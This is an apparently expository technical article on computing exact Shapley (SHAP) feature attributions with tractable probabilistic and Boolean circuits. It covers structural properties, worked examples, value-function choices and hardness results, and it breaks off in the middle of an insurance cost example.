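# Exact attribution of model predictions with tractable probabilistic circuits

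## What tractable circuits compute and what an exact attribution is

A probabilistic circuit is a graph of weighted sums, products and simple input distributions that computes a joint probability: the probability that a whole collection of variables takes a particular set of values. If the graph obeys certain structural rules, a single sweep through it also gives the probability of values for only some of the variables, exactly, in time proportional to the size of the graph. Researchers call circuits with guarantees of this kind tractable. (The word has nothing to do with the "circuits" that mechanistic interpretability looks for inside neural networks.)

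Feature attribution aims to determine how much each input feature contributed to a single prediction by a trained model, such as a prediction that a loan applicant will default. The most studied measure is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits a feature with its average effect over all the subsets of other features that might already be known. Thirty features have about a billion subsets, and each subset usually requires averaging the model's output over the features outside it, so general-purpose software samples subsets and returns estimates. Tractable circuits can compute averages over missing variables without sampling, so they may make it possible to compute exact scores in a reasonable time. This is possible for some combinations of model, data distribution and scoring rule, but proofs rule it out for others.

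### A circuit small enough to work by hand

*A Compositional Atlas of Tractable Circuit Operations for Probabilistic Inference* (Vergari, Choi and colleagues, 2021) describes circuits built from three kinds of unit. An input unit computes a simple function of one or a few variables, such as the probability that a coin shows heads. A product unit multiplies its inputs. A sum unit adds its inputs after multiplying each by a weight. A unit's scope is the set of variables it depends on, directly or through the units below it, and a circuit's size is its number of edges. A circuit is probabilistic if its output is never negative. The outputs need not add up to 1, because dividing them by their total gives a probability distribution.

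A good specimen comes from Poon and Domingos (2011), in *Sum-Product Networks*. It has two yes/no variables, X₁ and X₂, and each possible value has an indicator: x₁ stands for X₁ = 1, x̄₁ for X₁ = 0, and likewise for X₂. An indicator is 1 if the evidence permits that value and 0 if the evidence rules it out. The circuit computes

S = 0.5 (0.6x₁ + 0.4x̄₁)(0.3x₂ + 0.7x̄₂)
 + 0.2 (0.6x₁ + 0.4x̄₁)(0.2x₂ + 0.8x̄₂)
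 + 0.3 (0.9x₁ + 0.1x̄₁)(0.2x₂ + 0.8x̄₂)

This is a mixture of three components with weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The two variables are independent within each component. In the top line, X₁ is 1 with probability 0.6 and X₂ is 1 with probability 0.3.

For the complete evidence X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0, the indicators x₁ and x̄₂ are 1 and the other two are 0. The three lines give 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.096 and 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.216, which sum to 0.522. The same calculation gives 0.168 when both variables are 1, 0.082 when only X₂ is 1 and 0.228 when neither is. The four values sum to 1.

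Suppose that X₁ = 1 and X₂ is unknown. We leave both indicators of X₂ at 1, so every bracket for X₂ equals 1 and the circuit gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69. This matches the sum over the two values of X₂, 0.522 + 0.168, without listing those values separately. The difference is negligible with two variables, but with fifty binary variables of which ten are known, one sweep replaces a sum of about a trillion terms.

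A query like this, for the probability of some values with the other variables summed out, is called a marginal query. A conditional query takes two sweeps and a division. For example, the probability of X₂ = 0 given X₁ = 1 is 0.522 / 0.69, or about 0.757.

### Easy and hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of its input size. *Building Expressive and Tractable Probabilistic Generative Models* (Sidheekh and Natarajan, 2024) calls a model tractable for a query if the query can be answered exactly in polynomial time, so a model can be tractable for marginals but intractable for another query. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has any solution. It is #P-hard if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether any exist. Nobody has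 found a polynomial-time algorithm for a problem of either kind, and researchers generally believe none exists. Hardness describes the worst case in a class of inputs, so particular instances may still be quick to solve.

Computing marginals is #P-hard in graphical models such as Bayesian networks, which describe a distribution by a graph of dependencies between variables. Van den Broeck and Choi (2023) note in *Logic & Probabilistic Circuits* that even a rough approximation with a guaranteed error is NP-hard. Tractable circuits do not remove this difficulty, because their running time is linear in the size of the circuit and some distributions require an enormous circuit.

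### Four structural properties

A circuit is decomposable if the inputs of every product share no variables. The mixture above qualifies, because each product multiplies a bracket about X₁ by a bracket about X₂. Darwiche (2022), in *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits*, gives an example that does not. He multiplies two small circuits over variables A and B, with indicators a, ā, b and b̄:

(a + 2ā)(3ab + 4ab̄ + 5āb + 6āb̄)

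Both brackets depend on A. On complete inputs the product is correct by construction, giving 3, 4, 10 and 12 for the four states in the order of the terms. But when we compute the total weight of B = 1 by leaving both indicators of A at 1, the product gives 3 × 8 = 24 instead of the true total, 3 + 10 = 13. The surplus of 11 comes from cross terms such as a × 5āb, in which A is both 1 and 0. Darwiche says that such a circuit can look up values but cannot reason about them.

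Smoothness requires all the inputs of a sum to mention the same variables. The circuit 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ violates this condition. Its values on the four complete states are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which total 2, but it returns 1 when every indicator is set to 1. The left-hand input omits X₂, so it is counted once instead of once for each value of X₂. Multiplying that input by (x₂ + x̄₂) corrects this, because the factor equals 1 on any complete state and 2 when both indicators of X₂ are 1. The right-hand input needs the same correction for X₁. According to Darwiche, a whole circuit can be made smooth in quadratic time or less, so smoothness is seldom the obstacle, while decomposability takes more computation to enforce.

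Decomposability and smoothness are enough for a sweep to compute marginals. A walk down the circuit from its output follows every input of each product node and one input of each sum node, and it yields a set of variable values and a product of numbers. A lemma in *On Relaxing Determinism in Arithmetic Circuits* (2017) shows that decomposability prevents conflicting values in this set and smoothness ensures that every variable has a value. Each walk therefore represents exactly one complete state. A sweep on partial evidence computes the marginal by adding the products from all walks that agree with the evidence.

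Determinism is a stricter property, requiring that at most one term in each sum be non-zero for any complete input. The three-component mixture is not deterministic, because all three components are positive on every state. Determinism makes it easy to find the most probable state, meaning the most probable completion of everything unobserved, by replacing each sum with a maximum, evaluating the circuit from the bottom up, and then tracing the winning choices back down. Without determinism, several components may contribute to one state's probability, and the problem becomes NP-hard. Replacing sums with maxima would then give 0.216 for a state whose probability is 0.522. However, Darwiche notes that dropping determinism can make a circuit exponentially smaller.

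Determinism also cannot replace decomposability. Van den Broeck and Choi give a deterministic circuit, of size linear in the number of variables, whose most probable state is easy to find but whose total over all states is #P-hard to compute. Users therefore have to choose a kind of circuit that suits the query.

Two smooth, decomposable circuits are compatible if their products split the variables in the same way, perhaps after some reordering. A circuit that separates X₁ from X₂ and X₃ is incompatible with one that separates X₂ from X₁ and X₃, because they have no split in common. Vergari and colleagues show how to multiply compatible circuits unit by unit into a new decomposable circuit, in time proportional to the product of their sizes. They also prove that without compatibility the task is #P-hard, even if both circuits are deterministic and each follows a single splitting scheme of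 its own.

Attribution requires multiplying circuits because a model's average prediction is a sum, over all inputs, of probability times prediction. If one circuit represents the probabilities and another the predictions, we can compute the average by multiplying the circuits and running a marginal query on the result. The matching requirement doesn't apply when all the variables are independent, because the distribution is then a single product over separate variables, which can be regrouped to match any smooth, decomposable circuit.

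| Query | Properties that make it easy | Cost | Difficulty in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a complete state | None | One sweep | Easy |
| Marginal | Smooth, decomposable | One sweep | #P-hard |
| Conditional | Smooth, decomposable | Two sweeps and a division | #P-hard |
| Most probable state | Decomposable, deterministic | One sweep up, one down | NP-hard |
| Sum over all states of the product of two circuits | Compatible | Size of one times size of the other | #P-hard |

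### Boolean circuits and decision diagrams

Many models that people want to explain are classifiers with a yes/no output, which are naturally represented as Boolean circuits, graphs of AND, OR and NOT gates. The same structural properties apply to these circuits, with OR gates in place of sums and AND gates in place of products. Darwiche's survey focuses on circuits that negate only single variables. Such a circuit is called a d-DNNF (deterministic decomposable negation normal form) if it is also decomposable and deterministic.

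Decision trees and decision diagrams are special cases. *A Circus of Circuits* (Amarilli, Arenas and colleagues, 2024) describes a binary decision diagram as a graph whose inner nodes each test one variable and whose end points are labelled true or false. In a free diagram, no path tests the same variable twice, and an ordered diagram is a free diagram in which all paths test the variables in the same order. A binary decision tree is a diagram in which branches never merge. Replacing each node that tests a variable A with the formula (¬A ∧ α) ∨ (A ∧ β), where α is the "no" branch and β is the "yes" branch, turns a free diagram into a circuit. The or-gate is deterministic because A cannot have both values, and the and-gates are decomposable because nothing below them tests A again. Some functions have small free diagrams but only exponentially large ordered ones, and some have small d-DNNF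 circuits but only exponentially large free diagrams.

The classifier "if X₁ then X₂, otherwise X₃" can be written as the Boolean circuit (X₁ ∧ X₂) ∨ (¬X₁ ∧ X₃). Replacing "or" with plus and "and" with times turns it into a probabilistic circuit. If the three features are independent and equal 1 with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, then ¬X₁ has probability 0.4 and the circuit evaluates to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34, the probability that the classifier answers yes on a random input. If we instead smooth the circuit and give every variable and every negated variable the weight 1, the same evaluation counts the inputs that the classifier accepts, which is 4 out of 8.

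Determinism matters more for Boolean circuits than for probabilistic ones. A probabilistic circuit can compute marginals without it, because overlapping components add their probabilities. In a Boolean circuit, an or-gate outputs true even if two of its inputs are true for the same assignment, but replacing the gate with a sum would count that assignment twice. Counting satisfying assignments therefore requires determinism as well as decomposability, and so does computing a classifier's average prediction.

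Most of this theory is older than the interest in attribution. Randal Bryant introduced ordered decision diagrams in 1986. Knowledge compilation is the field that translates logical formulas into forms that answer queries quickly. Darwiche and Marquis published its standard classification of circuits in 2002, and in 2003 Darwiche used such circuits to compile Bayesian networks into sums and products. Sum-product networks, which Poon and Domingos presented in 2011, do not require determinism, and their weights are learned directly from data. By 2020 closely related objects went by half a dozen names, and Choi, Vergari and Van den Broeck (2020) proposed a common term in *Probabilistic Circuits*, an unfinished manuscript.

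### The Shapley value

Let a model f make a prediction f(x) for an input x with d features, and let N be the set of all of them. A coalition S is a subset of N whose members count as present. A value function v gives each coalition a number, typically the prediction one would expect if only the features in S were known. The Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

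where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i. The square bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The factor in front is the probability that, with the features arriving in random order, exactly the members of S come before i. So φᵢ is the average contribution of i over all d! orders of arrival. With two features there are two orders, and each bracket has weight one half. When the players are the input features of one prediction, people speak of SHAP scores.

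The case for this formula rests on four axioms, which the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out. The most important in practice is efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between the value of all the features together and the value of none. If v(∅) is the average prediction, the scores add up to the prediction minus that average. Symmetry gives equal scores to two features that contribute equally to every coalition. The dummy axiom gives a score of zero to a feature that never changes the value of any coalition. Linearity requires that the scores for a weighted sum of two value functions be the same weighted sum of their scores, so an ensemble that sums the outputs of its trees can be explained by scoring each tree separately and adding the scores.

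Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one rule satisfies all four axioms. In a game whose value is 1 if everyone in some group T is present and 0 otherwise, the dummy axiom gives nothing to players outside T, while symmetry and efficiency give each member 1/|T|. Every value function with v(∅) = 0 is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines the shares in every game. The theorem determines how to share v but leaves the choice of v open.

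### Three meanings of "absent"

A model requires a full input, but a coalition S contains only some of the features. We therefore need a way to handle the features outside S, which I call R in the formulas below.

The conditional value function infers the absent features from the present ones:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

The interventional value function draws them from the data distribution without regard to the present ones:

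v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

The baseline value function sets them to the values of one fixed reference input x′:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R)

The value v(∅) is the average prediction under the conditional and interventional rules. Under the baseline rule, it is f(x′), so baseline scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

Sarpong and Commey illustrate the consequences with f(x) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), a model that answers 1 only if both features are 1. Let the data follow the three-component mixture from above. The average prediction is then 0.168. Under the conditional rule, knowing X₁ = 1 raises the expected prediction to 0.168 / 0.69 = 0.243, and knowing X₂ = 1 raises it to 0.168 / 0.25 = 0.672. The score of X₁ is ½ [(0.243 − 0.168) + (1 − 0.672)], about 0.202, and X₂ gets the remaining 0.630. X₂ earns more because X₂ = 1 is the rarer event and so the more informative one. Other choices give other numbers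 for the same model and the same input:

| Value function | Distribution or reference | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | The mixture | 0.202 | 0.630 | 0.832 |
| Interventional | The mixture | 0.196 | 0.636 | 0.832 |
| Either of these | Two independent fair coins | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.750 |
| Baseline | x′ = (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Baseline | x′ = (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

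The top two rows are nearly the same because the mixture makes X₁ and X₂ nearly independent, and the two rules always agree under full independence. They can differ when the features are strongly dependent. For example, suppose X₁ is a fair coin, X₂ is an exact copy of it, and the model uses only X₁. At the input (1, 1), the interventional scores are ½ and 0, while the conditional scores are ¼ and ¼. The conditional rule gives half the credit to a feature the model never uses, and researchers disagree about whether that is a defect.

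### What an exact score is exact about

Every row of the table is exact. None contains sampling error, and they still disagree, because an exact score is relative to three choices.

An attribution is exact only relative to a model, a distribution and a value function. The model is the precise function f being explained. A classifier's probability and its log-odds are different functions and generally have different scores. If a circuit only imitates a neural network, exact scores for the circuit may not be exact for the network. The distribution determines the averages. In the earlier example, replacing the mixture with two fair coins changed the score of X₁ from about 0.2 to 0.375. A circuit can compute an expectation exactly under a distribution that describes the real population badly. Sarpong and Commey conclude that attributions are meaningful only relative to such assumptions and ask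 authors to report them along with the scores.

### Features and training records

The same formula works when the players are the records in a training set rather than the input features of one prediction. N is the set of all records, and v(S) is some result of training on S alone, such as the model's accuracy on test data or the probability it assigns to a particular outcome. A record's score is its average contribution when records are added to the training set in random order. A simpler measure uses only the record's contribution when it is added last, v(N) − v(N ∖ {i}), which is the effect of deleting record i from the full set.

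The computation depends on whether the players are features or training records. If a feature is missing at prediction time, the trained model stays the same and a circuit can sum the feature out. But removing a record before training produces a different model, with different weights and perhaps a different structure. Taken literally, the formula therefore requires a new training run for each coalition, and a thousand records have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coalitions. Marginal queries on a trained circuit are not enough to compute exact attributions for records. An exact method needs additional structure, either in the learning algorithm or in how the result depends on the data.

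## Computing SHAP scores on a circuit when features are independent

The simplest assumption about input features is that they are statistically independent, so the data distribution is one probability table per feature. The conditional and interventional rules then agree, and each absent feature varies according to its own table. The Shapley formula still has a term for every coalition, but two papers show how to avoid listing them. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to a short series of expected values. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2021) computes the scores directly on a circuit, gate by gate.

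Arenas and colleagues illustrate their method with a classifier for papers submitted to a conference. It accepts a paper that follows the guidelines (G) and has either a deep theoretical result (D) or both a new framework (W) and nice applications (A). As a Boolean circuit, this is

G ∧ (D ∨ (¬D ∧ W ∧ A))

The circuit is decomposable. The ¬D makes no difference to which papers get in, but it makes the circuit deterministic as well.

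The classifier accepts 5 of the 16 possible papers. If each feature is 1 with probability ½, the average prediction is 5/16. Suppose we want to explain the decision on a paper that has every feature except a deep result. The classifier accepts it, so by the efficiency axiom the four feature scores add up to 1 − 5/16 = 11/16.

### From expected values to scores

Efficiency also implies that computing all the SHAP scores is at least as hard as computing the average prediction. The scores add up to f(x) − E[f], so we can recover E[f] from them by evaluating the model once and subtracting. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove the converse, that we can compute every score in polynomial time if we have a procedure that returns the model's expected value for any feature probabilities we choose. The result holds for each function separately and assumes only that a single prediction takes polynomial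 time.

To see why, take a model with n + 1 yes/no features and code the observed value of each as 1. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i has its observed value, let f₁ be the model with feature i fixed at that value, and let f₀ be the model with feature i fixed at the other value. Before i joins a coalition S, the average prediction is a mixture of f₁ and f₀ with weights pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ. Afterwards it is the average of f₁ alone. The gain is (1 − pᵢ) times the difference between the averages of f₁ and f₀. Since the Shapley weight depends only on the size of S, we can group the coalitions by size:

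φᵢ = (1 − pᵢ) Σₖ k! (n − k)! / (n + 1)! × [V₁(k) − V₀(k)]

Here k runs from 0 to n, and V₁(k) is the sum of the averages of f₁, one for each coalition of k other features. V₀(k) is the same sum for f₀. The formula now contains only 2(n + 1) unknown numbers, although these sums can still run over a huge number of coalitions.

The trick for finding them is to choose a number z > 0 and shift every probability p to (p + z)/(1 + z). Van den Broeck and colleagues work out the effect by algebra, but a coin-tossing argument gives the same result. For each feature, toss a coin that shows heads with probability z/(1 + z). On heads, set the feature to its observed value, and on tails draw it from its usual table. The feature then has its observed value with probability z/(1 + z) + p/(1 + z), which is exactly the shifted probability. The features that came up heads form a random coalition, and any particular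 coalition of size k arises with probability zᵏ/(1 + z)ⁿ. Writing E_z for the average under the shifted probabilities, we get

(1 + z)ⁿ E_z[f₁] = V₁(0) + V₁(1) z + V₁(2) z² + … + V₁(n) zⁿ

The right-hand side is a polynomial of degree n in z, and its coefficients are the numbers we want. Since n + 1 points determine such a polynomial, we can compute the expected value for n + 1 different values of z and solve a linear system for the coefficients. We then repeat this for f₀.

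In the conference example, consider the score for following the guidelines. A paper that ignores them is always rejected, so f₀ is zero everywhere. With G fixed at 1, the classifier accepts if D holds or if both W and A hold. Let q = (½ + z)/(1 + z) be the shifted probability that a feature has its observed value. The observed value of D is 0, so D holds with probability 1 − q, and the expected value of f₁ is (1 − q) + q³.

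| z | q | Expected value of f₁ | Expected value × (1 + z)³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 43/64 | 5.375 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 161/216 | 20.125 |
| 3 | 7/8 | 407/512 | 50.875 |
| 4 | 9/10 | 829/1000 | 103.625 |

The only cubic through these four points is 0.625 + 1.75z + 2z² + z³. Its constant term, 0.625, is the acceptance rate among papers that follow the guidelines when nothing else is known. The Shapley weights for coalitions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 other features are 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, so the score is

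½ × (0.625/4 + 1.75/12 + 2/12 + 1/4) = 23/64

The number of expected values grows in proportion to the number of features, n, and solving the equations takes time of order n³. If the model is a d-DNNF circuit, each expected value takes one sweep of the circuit, so the total time is linear in the circuit's size and polynomial in n. Linear systems of this type, called Vandermonde systems, tend to magnify rounding errors as they grow, so large calculations need exact fractions or high precision.

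To handle features with more than two values, Van den Broeck and colleagues only have to merge all the values other than the observed one into a single "other" value and average the model's output over them. This leaves the scores unchanged, because the Shapley formula only fixes a feature at its observed value or averages over all its values.

The argument needs independence so that it can randomize each feature separately. When features depend on each other, SHAP scores can be hard to compute even if the average prediction is easy to compute.

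### Gate by gate through the circuit

Arenas and colleagues obtain the same coefficients without solving any equations. Their algorithm gives each gate a list of numbers, one for every coalition size from 0 up to the number of variables below the gate. The entry for size k is the sum of the gate's average output over all coalitions of k of those variables. Working upwards from the inputs, the algorithm fills in the lists with these rules:

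| Gate | Entry for coalition size k |
|---|---|
| Variable | Its probability of being 1 for k = 0, its observed value for k = 1 |
| Constant | The constant itself, for k = 0 |
| Not | The number of coalitions of size k, minus the input's entry for k |
| Or | The sum of the two inputs' entries for k |
| And | The sum of all products of one entry from each input whose sizes add up to k |

The rule for not-gates holds because, for each coalition, the average of "not g" is 1 minus the average of g. At an or-gate, determinism guarantees that at most one input is true, so the output equals the sum of the inputs. The or-gate rule also requires smoothness, because both lists must refer to the same variables.

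At an and-gate, decomposability means every coalition splits in exactly one way into a part for each input. Since the inputs share no variables and the features are independent, the inputs are independent too, so the average of their product is the product of their averages. Collecting these products by total coalition size is a convolution, the same operation as multiplying polynomials in z whose coefficients are the entries in each list.

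Here is the calculation for the or-gate in the conference example, with each list starting at size 0. The inputs W and A both have the list [1/2, 1]. D has the list [1/2, 0], because its observed value is 0, and the rule for not-gates gives [1/2, 1] for ¬D. Convolving the lists of ¬D, W and A gives [1/8, 3/4, 3/2, 1].

The other input to the or-gate is D alone, so it lacks W and A. To make the gate smooth, the algorithm joins D to a small circuit over W and A that is always true. That circuit's list is [1, 2, 1], the number of coalitions of each size. Convolving it with [1/2, 0] gives [1/2, 1, 1/2, 0], and adding the result to the first input's list gives [5/8, 7/4, 2, 1] for the or-gate. These are the four coefficients we found above by evaluating the model at four values of z.

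To score one feature, the algorithm evaluates the circuit twice, replacing the feature by the constant 1 and then by the constant 0. It subtracts the second output list from the first, multiplies each entry by its Shapley weight and adds up the results. Finally, it multiplies the total by the feature's observed value minus its probability of being 1. This gives all four scores:

| Feature | Observed value | List with the feature set to 1 | List with the feature set to 0 | Score |
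|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 1 | 5/8, 7/4, 2, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 23/64 |
| Deep result | 0 | 1/2, 2, 5/2, 1 | 1/8, 3/4, 3/2, 1 | −9/64 |
| New framework | 1 | 3/8, 3/2, 2, 1 | 1/4, 3/4, 1/2, 0 | 15/64 |
| Nice applications | 1 | 3/8, 3/2, 2, 1 | 1/4, 3/4, 1/2, 0 | 15/64 |

The scores add up to 44/64, or 11/16, as they should. Following the guidelines has the highest score because no paper is accepted without it. The missing deep result has a negative score even though the classifier accepted the paper. If the other three features are known, D makes no difference, and both of its lists end in 1. But when the framework or the applications are unknown, learning that there is no deep result lowers the chance of acceptance.

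Smoothing the circuit can multiply its size by the number of features. An optimised version of the algorithm avoids this by leaving out the always-true circuits and using their known lists directly in the calculation at each or-gate. For a circuit with |C| edges and |X| features, it takes time of order |C| × |X|² per feature, counting each arithmetic operation as one step. Scoring every feature separately multiplies this by |X|. With a hundred features, |X|² is ten thousand, while computing one feature's score directly from the definition requires summing over 2⁹⁹ coalitions.

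The same group (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues) introduced the algorithm in an earlier paper, *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020), for the case in which all inputs are equally likely. The task is then to count accepted inputs by how many features they share with the input being explained. Of the five acceptable papers, one agrees with ours on a single feature, two agree on two features, one on three, and one (our own) on all four. A paper that agrees on three features is consistent with three of the four single-feature coalitions, and each coalition allows eight possible papers. The values of the single-feature coalitions therefore add up to (1×1 + 2×2 + 1×3 + 1×4)/8 = 3/2.

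The later paper also covers features with any finite number of values. The circuit's inputs then test conditions such as "colour = red", and only the rule for input gates changes. Arenas and colleagues leave continuous features as an open problem and suggest probabilistic circuits as a starting point.

### Which models have easy scores

Because of the equivalence with expected values, every known result about expected values also gives a result about SHAP scores. Van den Broeck and colleagues use this to sort common models into two groups. The table includes formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which are ANDs of clauses, each an OR of variables or their negations. Disjunctive normal form (DNF) swaps AND and OR.

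| Model | Scores under independence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Easy | The average prediction is the prediction at the feature means |
| Decision and regression trees | Easy | Each input reaches exactly one leaf, so the leaves' contributions add up |
| Forests and boosted ensembles that add or average their trees | Easy | The average of a sum is the sum of the averages |
| Factorization machines and regression circuits, which extend linear regression | Easy | Known algorithms compute their averages |
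| d-DNNF circuits and free or ordered decision diagrams | Easy | One sweep gives the average |
| CNF formulas of bounded treewidth, whose variables interact in a nearly tree-like way | Easy | They compile into small ordered decision diagrams |
| Logistic regression, with a probability as output | #P-hard | Its average encodes a counting problem |
| Neural networks with sigmoid units | #P-hard | A single unit is a logistic regression |
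| Naive Bayes classifiers and logistic circuits | #P-hard | They can express logistic regression |
| CNF and DNF formulas in general | #P-hard | The average gives the number of solutions |

For linear regression, the score has a closed formula: the feature's weight times the difference between its observed value and its mean.

In 2020 Lundberg and colleagues published an algorithm meant to compute SHAP scores on decision trees in polynomial time, but Van den Broeck and colleagues give an example showing that it is not correct as stated. Both methods above are correct for trees if the features are independent. For other models, the circuit method requires a suitable circuit, and Arenas and colleagues acknowledge that translating a trained model into one can take a lot of computation.

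### What happens without determinism or decomposability

When all inputs are equally likely, efficiency ties the scores to the number of inputs that a yes/no classifier accepts. For d features,

accepted inputs = 2ᵈ × (f(x) − the sum of the scores)

The conference example gives 16 × (1 − 11/16) = 5. Computing the scores is therefore at least as hard as counting accepted inputs, which is #P-hard for unrestricted Boolean circuits.

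Arenas and colleagues use this to show that neither determinism nor decomposability is enough alone. By De Morgan's laws, a ∧ b is the same as ¬(¬a ∨ ¬b), so we can remove every and-gate from a circuit in linear time, which makes it trivially decomposable. Removing every or-gate in the same way makes it trivially deterministic. If SHAP scores were easy to compute on circuits with just one of the two properties, they would be easy to compute on all Boolean circuits, and counting would be easy too.

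This proof relies on putting not-gates in the middle of the circuit, but forbidding them wouldn't solve the problem. A DNF formula negates only single variables and is decomposable as long as no term repeats a variable. But its terms may overlap, and counting its solutions is still #P-hard.

### Approximation and ranking for DNF formulas

Counting the solutions of a DNF formula exactly is hard, but Karp, Luby and Madras showed in 1989 that a randomised algorithm can come within any chosen percentage of the true number in polynomial time. Arenas and colleagues prove that no similar algorithm exists for SHAP scores unless NP = RP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. Most researchers consider this very unlikely.

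Their proof for general DNF formulas adds a new variable x to any formula ψ to form ψ ∨ x, then considers the score of x for an input in which x = 1. Once x is known, the output must be 1. If ψ is true for every input, the output was already certain, so the score of x is zero. If ψ is false for at least one input, the score is positive. An estimate guaranteed to be within, say, 50% of the true score would be zero exactly when the true score is zero, so it would reveal whether ψ is always true. Deciding that is as hard as deciding whether a general logical formula has a solution.

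The approximate counting algorithm doesn't help because the score of x depends on how often ψ is false. If ψ is true for nearly all inputs, an estimate within 1% of the number of solutions gives almost no information about how many inputs make ψ false.

The problem persists even for formulas with no negations and at most two variables per term, although it is trivial to check whether such a formula is always true. Here the proof uses cliques, which are sets of graph nodes that are all joined to one another. Arenas and colleagues turn a graph into a formula with one variable per node and a term a ∧ b for every pair of nodes not joined by an edge. The formula is false exactly when the nodes set to 1 form a clique. If we again add "∨ x" and explain the input in which every variable is 1, the score of x is a weighted count of the graph's cliques.

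They then replace each of the n nodes with n² copies, which are joined to each other and to all copies of the original node's neighbours. This exaggerates the effect of clique size so much that even a crude estimate of the score is enough to distinguish a graph with a clique of m nodes from one whose cliques all have at most m/3 nodes. Telling these graphs apart is known to be NP-hard.

Ranking features is no easier. For negation-free DNF formulas with up to three variables per term, no fast randomised algorithm can reliably decide which of two features has the higher score, again unless NP = RP. The proof uses a family of reference graphs whose scores have a simple formula. An algorithm that reliably compared scores could place an unknown graph between two neighbouring reference graphs and so estimate its score to within 90%, which the clique argument has already ruled out.

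These results concern relative error, and a small absolute error is much easier to achieve. We can estimate a feature's score by repeatedly picking a random order of features, drawing random values for the absent ones, and recording how much the prediction changes when that feature is added. For a yes/no classifier, each change lies between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 74,000 draws are enough to estimate the score to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many features there are. In the clique construction the scores are exponentially small, so an error of 0.01 would be far larger than the scores themselves. We can therefore still find the features with large scores, but the proofs rule out reliably ranking features whose scores are tiny or nearly equal.

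Arenas and colleagues had regarded DNF formulas as the natural candidate for a class in which exact SHAP scores are hard to compute but good relative approximations are easy to compute. They leave open whether any natural class of classifiers has this property.

### The output scale

Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features, w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and converts it into a probability with the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The weighted sum is the log-odds of the prediction. The model is linear on that scale, so the closed formula gives its SHAP scores. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing even the average prediction on the probability scale is #P-hard, including when all inputs are equally likely.

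The proof starts from the problem of counting the ways to split a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal totals. If we use the numbers as weights and multiply them all by a large constant, σ behaves almost like a step, so the average prediction is very nearly the share of subsets whose total exceeds a threshold set by w₀. The difference between the shares for thresholds just below and just above half of the grand total gives the number of equal splits. Explaining the yes/no label instead of the probability doesn't make the computation easier, because the average is then exactly the share of inputs above the threshold.

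A naive Bayes classifier assumes that features are independent within each class and applies Bayes' rule, which gives a formula of the same kind. Its probabilities are therefore just as hard to explain exactly, though its log-odds are easy to explain.

SHAP scores for the log-odds are easy to compute, but they may not explain the probability, because the two scales can rank the features differently. Suppose the log-odds are −3 + 6x₁ + x₂, the features equal 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, and we want to explain the input (1, 1).

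| Output | Average | Prediction at (1, 1) | Score of X₁ | Score of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2.7 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Probability | 0.872 | 0.982 | 0.088 | 0.022 |

X₂ has a higher score than X₁ for the log-odds, but for the probability, X₁'s score is about four times that of X₂. This is mainly because the probability falls steeply, to 0.12 or less, when x₁ = 0, whereas changing x₂ makes little difference when x₁ = 1.

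The hardness of logistic regression also depends on weights with many digits. If all the weights are whole multiples of some unit and their absolute values add up to M units, the weighted sum has at most M + 1 possible values. We can tabulate the probabilities of these values by adding one feature at a time, then use them to compute the average prediction. By the equivalence with expected values, the SHAP scores are then also easy to compute, as long as M is not too large. We can round a trained model's weights to make this possible, but the scores are then exact only for the rounded model.

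The choice of output also matters for tree ensembles. If a forest averages the outputs of its trees, its scores are easy to compute, but a forest that takes a majority vote can represent any DNF formula. A formula with k terms can be represented by k small trees, each of which outputs 1 if its term is true and 0 otherwise, plus k − 1 trees that always output 1. A majority of the 2k − 1 trees then outputs 1 exactly when at least one term is true, so computing exact scores for the vote is #P-hard.

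## The exact expected prediction when some features are unknown

Real features usually depend on each other, and the conditional value function is meant to take this into account. The value of a coalition S is then the model's average output over all completions of the absent features R, weighted by how probable each completion is given the features in S. Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, call this average the expected prediction and use it to classify examples with missing values. It can be written as a ratio:

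E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ] = Σ p(x_S, x_R) f(x_S, x_R) / p(x_S),

where the sum runs over all values x_R of the absent features. The denominator is a marginal query, which takes one sweep of a probabilistic circuit. The numerator combines two functions, so it is easy to compute only if the model and the distribution fit together. (A SHAP score also has to combine these values over all coalitions, which is a separate difficulty.)

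Suppose an insurer predicts yearly medical costs, in thousands of dollars, from whether a customer smokes and whether they cough:

| Smokes | Coughs | Probability | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.25 | 30 |
| Yes | No | 0.25 | 20 |
| No | Yes | 0.10 | 6 |
| No | No | 0.40 | 4 |

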